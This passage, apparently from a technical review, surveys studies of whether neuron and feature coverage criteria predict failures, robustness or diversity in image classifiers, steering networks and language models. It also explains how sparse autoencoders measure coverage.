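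One remedy is to include validity in the search. Dola and colleagues added their generative model's estimate to DeepXplore's score, so that the gradient also favors images that resemble the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the digit classifiers and 1.6 times as many for the house-number classifiers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, they used the same model to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, and no people checked whether the images were readable or whether the labels had stayed the same.

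## Does higher coverage mean more faults found? Studies of image and driving models

Researchers who recommend coverage criteria for neural networks may mean any of three things:

- Test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults.
- A tester who deliberately raises coverage finds more faults.
- Retraining a network on inputs from a coverage-guided search makes it more robust, so that it gives fewer wrong answers on adversarial examples.

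One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, coverage could be a fair way to grade test sets that people collect but a poor goal for a search, because a search can raise coverage with images that nobody would collect. Most of the evidence concerns failures, and only one of the studies below estimates the number of faults.

### Test-set size and the original evidence

Ma et al. and Kim et al. supported their criteria by showing that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to a test set, but this also doubled the number of tests.

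In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues compared how much adversarial and ordinary images raise coverage. They started with 5,000 ordinary images for ResNet-20, a classifier of small color pictures, and measured a multisection coverage of 58.5 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8 percent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 percent. A revised version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with a digit classifier. Its coverage rose from 61.5 to 65.9 percent with adversarial images and to 68.8 percent with ordinary ones. Multisection coverage therefore rises as a test set grows, whether or not the new tests cause failures. As in the debate over code coverage, researchers have to account for test-set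 size before they can draw conclusions about faults.

Plain neuron coverage has a different problem in that it can stop rising almost immediately. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100 percent of the neurons. They also found unusual misbehavior in networks after coverage had reached 100 percent. When every reasonable test set reaches full coverage, coverage can't correlate with the number of faults each set finds.

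### Test sets of equal size

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled for test-set size. They used nine network-dataset pairs, covering image classification, steering and speech recognition. For each pair and each way of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Each set mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. The experiments ran for more than six months.

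They then calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial examples. The correlation is 1 if sets with higher coverage always contain a larger share, −1 if they always contain a smaller one, and near 0 if the two have no consistent relationship. They called a correlation moderate from 0.4 and strong from 0.7. The table gives some results for sets of 1,000 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a very small change that alters the network's answer. For the steering networks, the team covered random parts of the image with patches or changed the lighting.

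| Network | Adversarial images | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage | Surprise coverage (likelihood-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | Carlini-Wagner | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
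| Dave, steering | Patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave, steering | Lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Chauffeur, steering | Patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The structural criteria did badly. Across 29 combinations of network and attack, multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage, the best of the five structural criteria, had a correlation of at least 0.4 in five and a significant negative correlation in three. Two criteria can also rank the same test sets in almost opposite orders, as multisection coverage and strong activation coverage would on the Chauffeur network with patches.

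Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs. It failed on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The networks for these datasets are less accurate, and Chen and colleagues point out that surprise depends on the class the network predicts, so a wrong prediction means the input is compared with training examples of the wrong class. In VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, many adversarial images had higher surprise than ordinary ones, but their values were so close together that they fell into only a few buckets and added little coverage.

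The good results for surprise coverage also depend on its upper limit. Kim and colleagues gave no rule for choosing it. The Tianjin team set it, as they suggested, to the highest surprise of any test input, which excludes no inputs. When the team lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. A tester who doesn't know the right limit therefore can't tell whether a higher score is good or bad.

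### Adversarial examples in place of ordinary failures

Adversarial examples are convenient for these experiments because they are plentiful, but the result can depend on which kind researchers use. For the Dave steering network, strong activation coverage correlated at 0.53 with the share of patched images and at −0.65 with the share of images with altered lighting.

A similar difference appeared between attacks on ResNet-20. The correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in one step, but only 0.06 to 0.14 with three attacks that try to keep the change small. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the one-step method's larger changes, which more easily push neurons outside their training range. If so, the criterion mainly measures how large an attack's changes are.

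The team also built test sets from ordinary images alone and correlated coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. The correlation was not significant in 45 of 61 cases, positive but weak in 13, and negative in three, and it never reached 0.4.

This result is weaker than it looks, because random sets of ordinary images differ too little to test the claim well. ResNet-50 got 31.7 percent of its ImageNet test images wrong, so 95 percent of random sets of 1,000 images would have error rates between roughly 29 and 35 percent. LeNet-5 got 1.3 percent of the digits wrong, so a typical set contains only about 13 failures. Even a useful criterion could have trouble ranking sets this similar. The experiment does show that coverage helps little in choosing between random samples of the same data, a choice testers may face.

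### Structural criteria and surprise coverage together

The revised Tianjin study reached more favorable conclusions by judging test sets on more than their share of failing inputs. Yan, Chen and colleagues used ten pairs of networks and datasets, including one for text, and again controlled for test-set size. They also measured how many of the possible classes each test set contained, and examined sets limited to a tenth of the classes, such as a set of handwritten 4s.

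They added a structural criterion from *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020). This criterion, importance-driven coverage, selects the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions and groups each one's activations into clusters. It then measures what share of the possible combinations of clusters the tests produce. If three important neurons have two, three and two clusters, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and tests that produce six of them achieve 50 percent coverage. In their own experiments, Gerasimou and colleagues found the criterion useful for assessing how much the inputs in a test set vary in meaning.

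In the table of the Tianjin team's main results, the structural criteria are neuron coverage, top-*k* neuron coverage, multisection coverage and importance-driven coverage.

| | Share of failing inputs, all classes present | Share of failing inputs, a tenth of the classes present | Number of classes in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural criteria | No positive correlation | Positive correlation | Positive correlation |
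| Surprise coverage | Positive correlation | Positive correlation | No clear positive correlation |

Yan, Chen and colleagues conclude that surprise coverage and structural criteria complement each other. Surprise coverage can guide a search toward failures, but the search may find many of the same kind. Structural criteria can keep the tests varied. The team also suggests that a search guided by a structural criterion should start from seeds in a few classes. This may work because images from many classes already activate most of the neurons, so failures can add little coverage.

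These are the best results for structural criteria in a study that controls for size, and they lead to practical advice for testers. However, the measure of variety is rather coarse, because a set with every class may still contain only easy examples of each. A tester with labeled data can also count the classes directly, without measuring activations.

### Faults and the diversity of inputs

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* addresses the question of faults most directly. It compares a test set's coverage with the number of failure clusters the set reveals, which it uses to estimate the number of faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that coverage didn't correlate with the number of clusters in sets of natural images. It didn't correlate with the diversity of the images either, which casts doubt on the argument for pursuing coverage to make tests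 more varied.

They also tested measures of diversity that don't use the network under test at all. The most successful, geometric diversity, describes each image by a list of features from a separate image network and treats the list as an arrow. If the rows of a matrix *V* are these arrows, then:

geometric diversity = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a diversity of 1. If the second arrow is instead (0.8, 0.6), which points closer to the direction of the first, the diversity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0.

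Geometric diversity was a much better guide to the number of faults than the coverage criteria, and was faster to compute. The comparison favors diversity because the clusters of failures are also based on image features, so sets with varied features are likely to reach more clusters. This bias doesn't explain why coverage had no correlation with faults.

Neural coverage (NLC) was partly a response to such results. In the first version of their NLC paper, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that earlier neuron criteria have little correlation with the quality of a test set. They argued that a criterion should be based on the distribution of a layer's outputs, and reported that NLC correlates with the diversity of test sets for both images and text. The objections to how their experiments rank test sets also apply to this evidence.

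*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) also reported mixed results. Some neuron criteria correlated with how comprehensive a test set is, but the same criteria did poorly in a second analysis, which checked whether their values stay stable when they should. A criterion can therefore correlate with comprehensiveness on average and still be unreliable for comparing two particular test sets.

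### Raising coverage during an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested what happens when someone makes coverage a goal, which correlations between existing test sets don't show. They used 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks. Four classified digits, two classified small color pictures and two predicted steering angles. The networks ranged in size from 478 to 563,210 neurons.

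Each test set started with 100 images, spread evenly over the classes. The team altered them with one of two attacks, Carlini-Wagner or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. To raise coverage at the same time, they added a regularizer, an extra term in the score that the attack optimizes. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the score to minimize was:

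α × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × Σ (unevenness of each layer)

The attack loss is low when the network gives a wrong answer. Unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a layer's activations and a perfectly even distribution. If *p*ᵢ is neuron *i*'s share of the total activation in a layer of *m* neurons, it equals:

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*m* *p*ᵢ)

For example, a layer with activations of 8, 1, 1 and 0 has an unevenness of about 0.75. When these activations are scaled to between 0 and 1, only one neuron passes a threshold of 0.2. If the attack changes the activations to 4, 3, 3 and 2, unevenness falls to 0.03 and three neurons pass the threshold. The team varied the weight λ from 0 to 100,000 and usually applied the term to one layer at a time.

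The term worked as intended at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 23 percent of the neurons on average, and the altered images covered 17 percent more neurons.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with three properties of the test sets:

- Defect detection is the share of altered images that the network got wrong.
- Naturalness has two measures, both using a separate image network. The Inception Score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance is low when the altered images have similar features to the originals.
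- Balance measures how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. It is 1 if each of ten classes gets a tenth of the answers and 0 if one class gets them all.

There were 64 results for each property. For defect detection and balance, they came from eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. For naturalness, they came from four networks, because the team left out the digits, and from two attacks, four thresholds and two measures. The team called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7.

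| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In the table, a positive result for naturalness means that images became more natural as coverage rose. The team illustrates the loss of naturalness with two of its test sets. The set with 29 percent coverage had an Inception Score of 1.97 and a distance of 0.10 from the originals. The set with 33 percent coverage had a score of 1.48 and a distance of 2.96, and its images were visibly more distorted.

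Another experiment showed how a search can raise coverage without exploring much. In the network tested, the digit 8 usually activated the most neurons and 6 the fewest. The team took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 percent. The network then labeled 45 percent of the altered images as 8, because the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make other digits look like an 8 to the network.

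The team also checked test sets from DeepXplore and DeepTest, in case its own method had caused the results. DeepXplore's sets showed no strong positive correlation between coverage and any of the three properties, and DeepTest's showed one only for balance. Many of the images from both tools were completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn that searching for higher coverage alone can damage other qualities of a test set.

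### What the extra goal and the threshold do to the results

Counting the 33 negative results for defect detection overstates the evidence of harm, because only ten were −0.3 or lower and only one was strong. The 64 results also aren't independent, because the four thresholds apply to the same test sets. Both strong positive results came from one network under one attack, at neighboring thresholds.

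Part of the harm probably came from how the team raised coverage. The attacks' average success rate was 65 percent without the extra term, 53 percent when its weight λ was 1, and 35 percent when λ was 100,000. Adding a second goal to an attack will usually make it worse at the first, whatever the second is. Isolating the effect of coverage would require a comparison with an unrelated extra term of the same weight. For a tester with limited time, the lower success rate matters whatever its cause, and it matches DeepXplore's own results, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements.

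The threshold can even reverse the answer. These are the correlations with coverage for a digit classifier with ten fully connected layers under the Carlini-Wagner attack:

| Threshold for coverage | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Balance of predicted classes | 0.77 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.02 |

Coverage and defect detection appear negatively related at a threshold of 0 but positively related at 0.2, so a researcher who used only one threshold would reach a conclusion that depended on that choice. The regularizer is partly responsible, since making activations more even can also weaken the strongest ones. In one steering network, the regularizer raised coverage by 10 percent at a threshold of 0 and lowered it by 16 percent at 0.75.

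The two rows of the table are nearly mirror images because successful attacks tend to make the network's predictions less balanced. The original images are evenly spread over the classes, so an accurate network's predictions start out balanced. Each successful attack changes a prediction, and the new predictions tend to favor some classes. A test set that detects many defects will therefore often have unbalanced predictions, so a poor result for balance shouldn't count as a separate argument against coverage.

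In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) added inputs to a test set step by step and compared how different criteria changed. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with neuron coverage at 0.9. Neuron coverage is therefore, in effect, several different measurements, and a finding at one threshold may not hold at another.

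### Finding failures without new coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, proposed another explanation for the early successes of coverage-guided tools. The finer criteria divide a network's activations into a huge number of small regions. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse in them. A tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, and will probably reach new regions as it searches. They concluded that the reported failures were more likely due to the search for wrong answers than to high coverage.

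Yan, Tao and colleagues later tested this idea more directly by changing a gradient attack to limit the increase in coverage while it searched for wrong answers. The attack still succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on all eight of their image classifiers. So failures are easy to find even when the increase in coverage is limited, at least if adversarial examples count as failures.

They also compared DeepHunter, which uses coverage guidance, with PGD, which doesn't. Each tool altered 1,000 images for each network. The networks misclassified 62 to 94 percent of DeepHunter's images and 89 to 100 percent of PGD's, and PGD did better on seven of the eight networks. PGD's largest change to any pixel was also 3 to 100 times smaller on average.

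Yan, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing pixel changes is unfair to DeepHunter. It can rotate or shift an image, which changes many pixels a great deal without changing what the image shows. The tools also differ in much more than coverage, since PGD follows a gradient while DeepHunter alters images at random. So the experiment shows that a gradient is a very effective guide to adversarial examples, but not that coverage makes DeepHunter worse than it would be with no guidance.

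Yang and colleagues (2022) replicated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They used more ways of generating tests and added a larger network and a dataset of higher-resolution images. They confirmed the main result, that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones at finding wrong answers and improving robustness.

### Retraining and robustness

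The original papers gave retraining as a practical reason to use coverage. For example, Kim and colleagues reported improvements of up to 77.5 percent against adversarial examples after retraining guided by surprise. To test the benefits of retraining more broadly, some experiments measure whether networks become more robust as the coverage of their training data rises, and others compare retraining methods.

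Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest of these studies, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, with 100 networks and 25 measures of coverage, robustness, attack and defense. They found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage doesn't help to improve robustness.

Yan, Tao and colleagues followed individual networks as their training data grew. They generated a large pool of adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised coverage the most to the training data, and retrained the network. They did this ten times. Coverage rose at every stage, but none of their 11 measures of robustness and attack quality improved steadily. Across all the networks, the correlations between these measures and 12 coverage criteria were between −0.4 and 0.4.

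Each stage of this experiment also added more adversarial examples to the training set, which should have improved robustness regardless of coverage. The lack of steady improvement is therefore stronger evidence against coverage. But 2,500 images are only about 4 percent of the 60,000 training images for the digit classifiers, so adding that many might have little effect on robustness, however well they were chosen.

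The same team then compared two kinds of retraining. One used images from coverage-guided testing, and the other was PGD-based adversarial training, in which the network trains on PGD images generated against its current weights. The table gives accuracy after retraining for three of the networks, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Network | Retraining method | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
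|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | Coverage-guided | 98.7% (−0.3) | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-5, digits | PGD | 97.0% (−2.0) | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% (+30.3) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-3, house numbers | Coverage-guided | 94.3% (+1.7) | 84.5% (+5.1) | 1.1% (+1.1) |
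| SADL-3, house numbers | PGD | 87.7% (−4.9) | 74.1% (−5.2) | 50.6% (+50.6) |

Each method mostly protected a network against the kind of image used in its training. Coverage-guided retraining helped a little with further coverage-guided images and hardly at all against PGD. PGD training helped a great deal against PGD, but made the house-number and CIFAR-10 networks slightly worse on coverage-guided images. PGD training also somewhat reduced each network's accuracy on ordinary images. In one case coverage-guided retraining failed completely, and VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93 percent to 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The team attributes this to the large changes in DeepHunter's images, which they say made the training hard to complete.

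The gains from coverage-guided retraining don't show that coverage is useful, because the experiment has no comparison group of networks trained on the same kinds of altered images selected without coverage. Training on blurred and rotated images will usually make a network better at handling them, however the images were chosen.

It does show that the two kinds of tool find different failures. Yan, Tao and colleagues attributed this to differences in how the tools alter images. PGD makes only changes that a gradient can guide, while DeepHunter can also make others. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-driven tools to changes that a gradient can guide. PGD training still failed to repair the errors those tools found, so the explanation is at best incomplete. An adversarially trained network therefore still needs tests with other kinds of alteration, and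 coverage-driven tools are one source of them, even if coverage isn't what makes the tools work.

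## Coverage in language models: neurons and learned features

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that take an image and return one answer. A language model instead reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token and passes it through a series of blocks that add to it. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

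A neuron in a transformer has one activation for each token in a text. Before measuring coverage, a tester has to decide which values count as neurons and how to combine each neuron's activations across tokens.

### Which values count as neurons

The neurons usually considered for coverage in a language model are in its feed-forward layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the original design, in which a layer receives *d* numbers, computes the values of 4*d* neurons from them, and combines those values into *d* outputs. If *d* is 4,096, the layer has 16,384 neurons.

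A tester could also measure coverage over the 4,096 outputs. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for the attention and feed-forward layers of four models. Each output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's neuron activations, so a high output doesn't show which neurons were active.

Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use gated layers, in which a neuron multiplies two numbers:

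activation = Swish(*g*) × *u*

Both *g* and *u* are weighted sums of the layer's input. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU: Swish(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to 0 when *g* is large and negative. A tester could record *u*, Swish(*g*) or their product, which *Prox* (2026) defines as three separate quantities.

The product can be strongly negative. If *g* is 3, Swish(*g*) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when *u* is 2 and −5.7 when *u* is −2. Counting only activations above zero would miss the second case, even though the neuron affects later layers just as strongly.

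*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also points out that a neuron's effect stays the same if the weights for *u* and the neuron's output weights all change sign. Changing these signs could therefore change a model's neuron coverage without changing its answer to any text. Applying the threshold to the absolute value of the activation avoids this problem.

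Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, used a criterion specific to attention layers to measure how thoroughly tests exercise them. With it, they shrank test sets from CheckList, a black-box method for testing language models, by more than 60 percent on average while keeping the failing tests. Many of the tests were evidently redundant, but removing near-duplicates without looking at activations might have worked as well.

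Thresholds are harder to choose in language models than in small image networks. Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B-it, because activation sizes differ so much between models. With these thresholds, 1,500 everyday questions and instructions covered 93 percent of the feed-forward outputs in Pythia but only 52 percent in Gemma. The difference may come from the thresholds rather than from how well the questions exercise each model. Activations in Llama also grew from block to block, so a single threshold is easier to pass in later blocks.

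Criteria based on each neuron's range of values on the training data are hardly practical at this scale, because the tester would have to run the model on all of that data. Zhou and colleagues left out these criteria and surprise coverage. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

### How to combine activations over a text

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 on a five-token text, and the threshold is 1. The table shows three ways to combine these activations, and what happens if the text continues for 15 more tokens on which the neuron is inactive.

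| Rule | Five tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0, not covered | 0, not covered |
| Average | 1.2, covered | 0.3, not covered |
| Maximum | 6, covered | 6, covered |

Zhou and colleagues used the last token of the query for their main comparison. A token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token can reflect the whole query. But a neuron that responded to a name at the start of the query may be inactive at the last token.

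The average keeps long texts from dominating but can hide a strong response to a single word, just as it can hide a small object in an image. The maximum preserves that response but gives longer texts more chances to pass the threshold. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of learned features (explained below) it activates. A fair comparison of test sets should therefore match the number of tokens as well as the number of texts.

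Some models also add the same special token to the start of every text. If the tester includes it when measuring coverage, any neuron that responds to it will count as covered after the first test. The tester must also decide whether to include the model's answer. Including it captures more of the model's behavior, but a long answer can then raise coverage just as a long question does.

### Coverage of paraphrases, errors and noise

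Zhou and colleagues tested whether coverage distinguishes new questions from reworded ones. They began with 1,500 queries and had GPT-4 paraphrase 500 of them. In one test they added the paraphrases to the original set. In another they replaced 500 other queries with the paraphrases, which kept the set the same size but made it less varied. The table gives the average change in coverage of the attention outputs across the four models, relative to the original set.

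| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Paraphrases in place of other queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | −4.0% |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | +7.5% | −5.6% |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | +33.0% | −0.2% |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | +24.1% | −5.6% |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | +2.8% | +0.7% |

Top-*k* patterns mostly reflected the number of texts, since adding 500 to a set of 1,500 makes it 33.3 percent larger. Neuron coverage and top-*k* coverage fell with the loss of variety, but only by about 5 percent when a third of the queries were reworded copies. NLC should also have fallen, but it rose slightly.

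Zhou and colleagues treat paraphrases as redundant, so they prefer coverage criteria that respond little to them. This preference is debatable when the goal is to find failures, because language models can change their answer when a question is reworded or its answer options are reordered. A paraphrase may therefore expose a failure that the original did not.

Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models*, examined how coverage relates to errors and variety. They sorted the existing criteria by what each one counts and by how its memory and computing needs grow with model size, then selected representative ones that were feasible to compute.

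In a test of whether coverage is linked to errors, alterations that caused errors added only about 0.32 percent more coverage than harmless noise. A fuzzing loop guided by these criteria would therefore keep harmless changes almost as readily as harmful ones. Without the comparison with noise, a rise in coverage after an error-causing change would look like evidence that coverage detects errors.

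The results for diversity were better. Coverage ranked test sets in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 cases for classification tasks, and in 44 of 56 cases when text-generation tasks were included, about 79 percent each time. Yan, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, where structural criteria tracked the number of classes in a test set better than its share of failures.

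Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the generation of new tests. They report a modest benefit, but give it as 4.56 percent in the abstract and 3.35 percent in the introduction. The models in the study were small and old by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. If so, a tester may get a more meaningful measure of coverage by counting features rather than neurons.

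A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these features from a model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, for example halfway through the residual stream. Each token gives a list of numbers, **x**.
2. An encoder turns **x** into a much longer list of feature activations. For feature *i*, the activation is *f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ).
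3. A decoder rebuilds **x** from these. Each feature has a direction **d**ᵢ, and the decoder computes **x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following sum small:

|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ|**d**ᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few of them.

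For example, let **x** be (3, 4), let **b** be zero, and let three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild **x** exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, at a penalty of 7λ. It can also rebuild **x** with an activation of 5 on the third feature alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favors the second reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature activations.

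In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals.

About 65 percent of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. If a tester defines coverage as the share of all 34 million features that a test set activates, even a very large test set will probably stay below about 35 percent.

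Coverage also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest one had a single feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven narrower ones. One text about the city could cover the whole topic in the smallest autoencoder but only a small part of it in the largest.

### Feature coverage for choosing training data

Li and colleagues introduced a coverage measure based on such features at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Feature Activation Coverage compares a dataset with a reference dataset for the same task:

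coverage = (task-relevant features of the reference dataset that the other dataset also activates) / (task-relevant features of the reference dataset)

If the reference dataset activates 200 relevant features and another dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75 percent. Activating 500 more features unrelated to the task doesn't change the result. Neuron coverage doesn't filter for relevance, so unusual but irrelevant inputs can raise it.

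Li and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between the coverage of a training dataset and the resulting model's performance on the task. They also reported that training on 2,000 examples chosen with the help of this measure gave results comparable to training on 300,000 examples from another method.

This is a much stronger relationship than any study has found between neuron coverage and failures, but it concerns training data, which helps a model if it contains what the model needs to learn. A tester needs inputs that the model gets wrong. A test set could activate every relevant feature with easy questions that the model answers correctly, just as ordinary tests can cover a whole program without triggering a fault.

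Other work on training data also supports using features, though less dramatically. Yang and colleagues used a rule very close to AFL's. They went through a dataset and kept an example only if it activated a feature that no previously kept example had activated. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the kept examples and tested how often it followed all the instructions in a prompt.

The coverage rule had a clear advantage only for the smallest selection. When it chose 1,000 training examples from a collection called Alpaca, the model succeeded on 26.8 percent of the prompts, compared with 21.6 percent for the best of four other selection methods. With 3,000 examples, the model reached 29.8 percent, slightly less than the 30.3 percent from choosing the longest instructions. Training on all 52,000 examples gave 36.2 percent.

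*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no rule with a score in which each further example of a feature still counts, but less than the one before. If the score were the square root of a feature's total activation, three examples with an activation of 1 would add 1, 0.41 and 0.32 in turn. Models of three sizes performed better on average after training on the 50,000 examples the method selected than after training on the full pool of 939,000.

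Coverage only partly explains this result. Cui and colleagues also weighted each example by a quality score, because rare or noisy examples can add a lot of coverage without being useful. The score tended to favor shorter examples, so they also set quotas for length.

### Does feature coverage help find failures?

No study yet appears to have built test sets of equal size, measured their feature coverage and checked whether the sets with higher coverage reveal more failures or faults. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It computes two scores for each learned feature, or "concept", over a collection of standard tests.

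The coverage score is the feature's total activation in a test set divided by the average total for all features, so a score of 1 means average coverage. The model score shows how well the model does on questions that involve the feature:

model score = Σ (result on question *i* × feature's activation on question *i*) / Σ (feature's activation on question *i*)

Suppose a feature has average activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The model's score for the feature is (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / 1 = 0.2, while its ordinary accuracy is 67 percent.

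Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten test collections. They found 314 features, about 1 percent of the total, that were practically absent from all ten. Some concerned explaining the assistant's own limitations, and others legal compliance. The features on which the model scored lowest included those for politely refusing inappropriate requests and for historical dates.

A list like this is more useful to a tester than a list of inactive neurons, because the tester can write new tests from each feature's description. But a low model score doesn't prove that the feature is related to the failures. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may simply be active on the hardest questions. They don't test whether adding questions about poorly covered features would expose more failures than adding the same number of other questions.

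Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked more closely at how features relate to wrong answers, using two small Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer was wrong from the features active at the end of the prompt, with an average score of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

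However, changing individual features rarely corrected the answers. Changing selected features in the question or answer options corrected the answer in 0.189 percent of trials that had begun with a wrong one, compared with 0.058 percent for randomly chosen active features.

The team adapted an earlier method for predicting errors and found that 95.5 percent of the features the method relied on were too closely tied to the form of the question, such as the prompt format, the answer's letter or the order of the options. If such features count toward coverage, a tester can probably raise coverage just by changing the layout of the questions.

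### Features that the autoencoder misses

Feature coverage can reveal gaps only among the features the autoencoder has found. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion active features.

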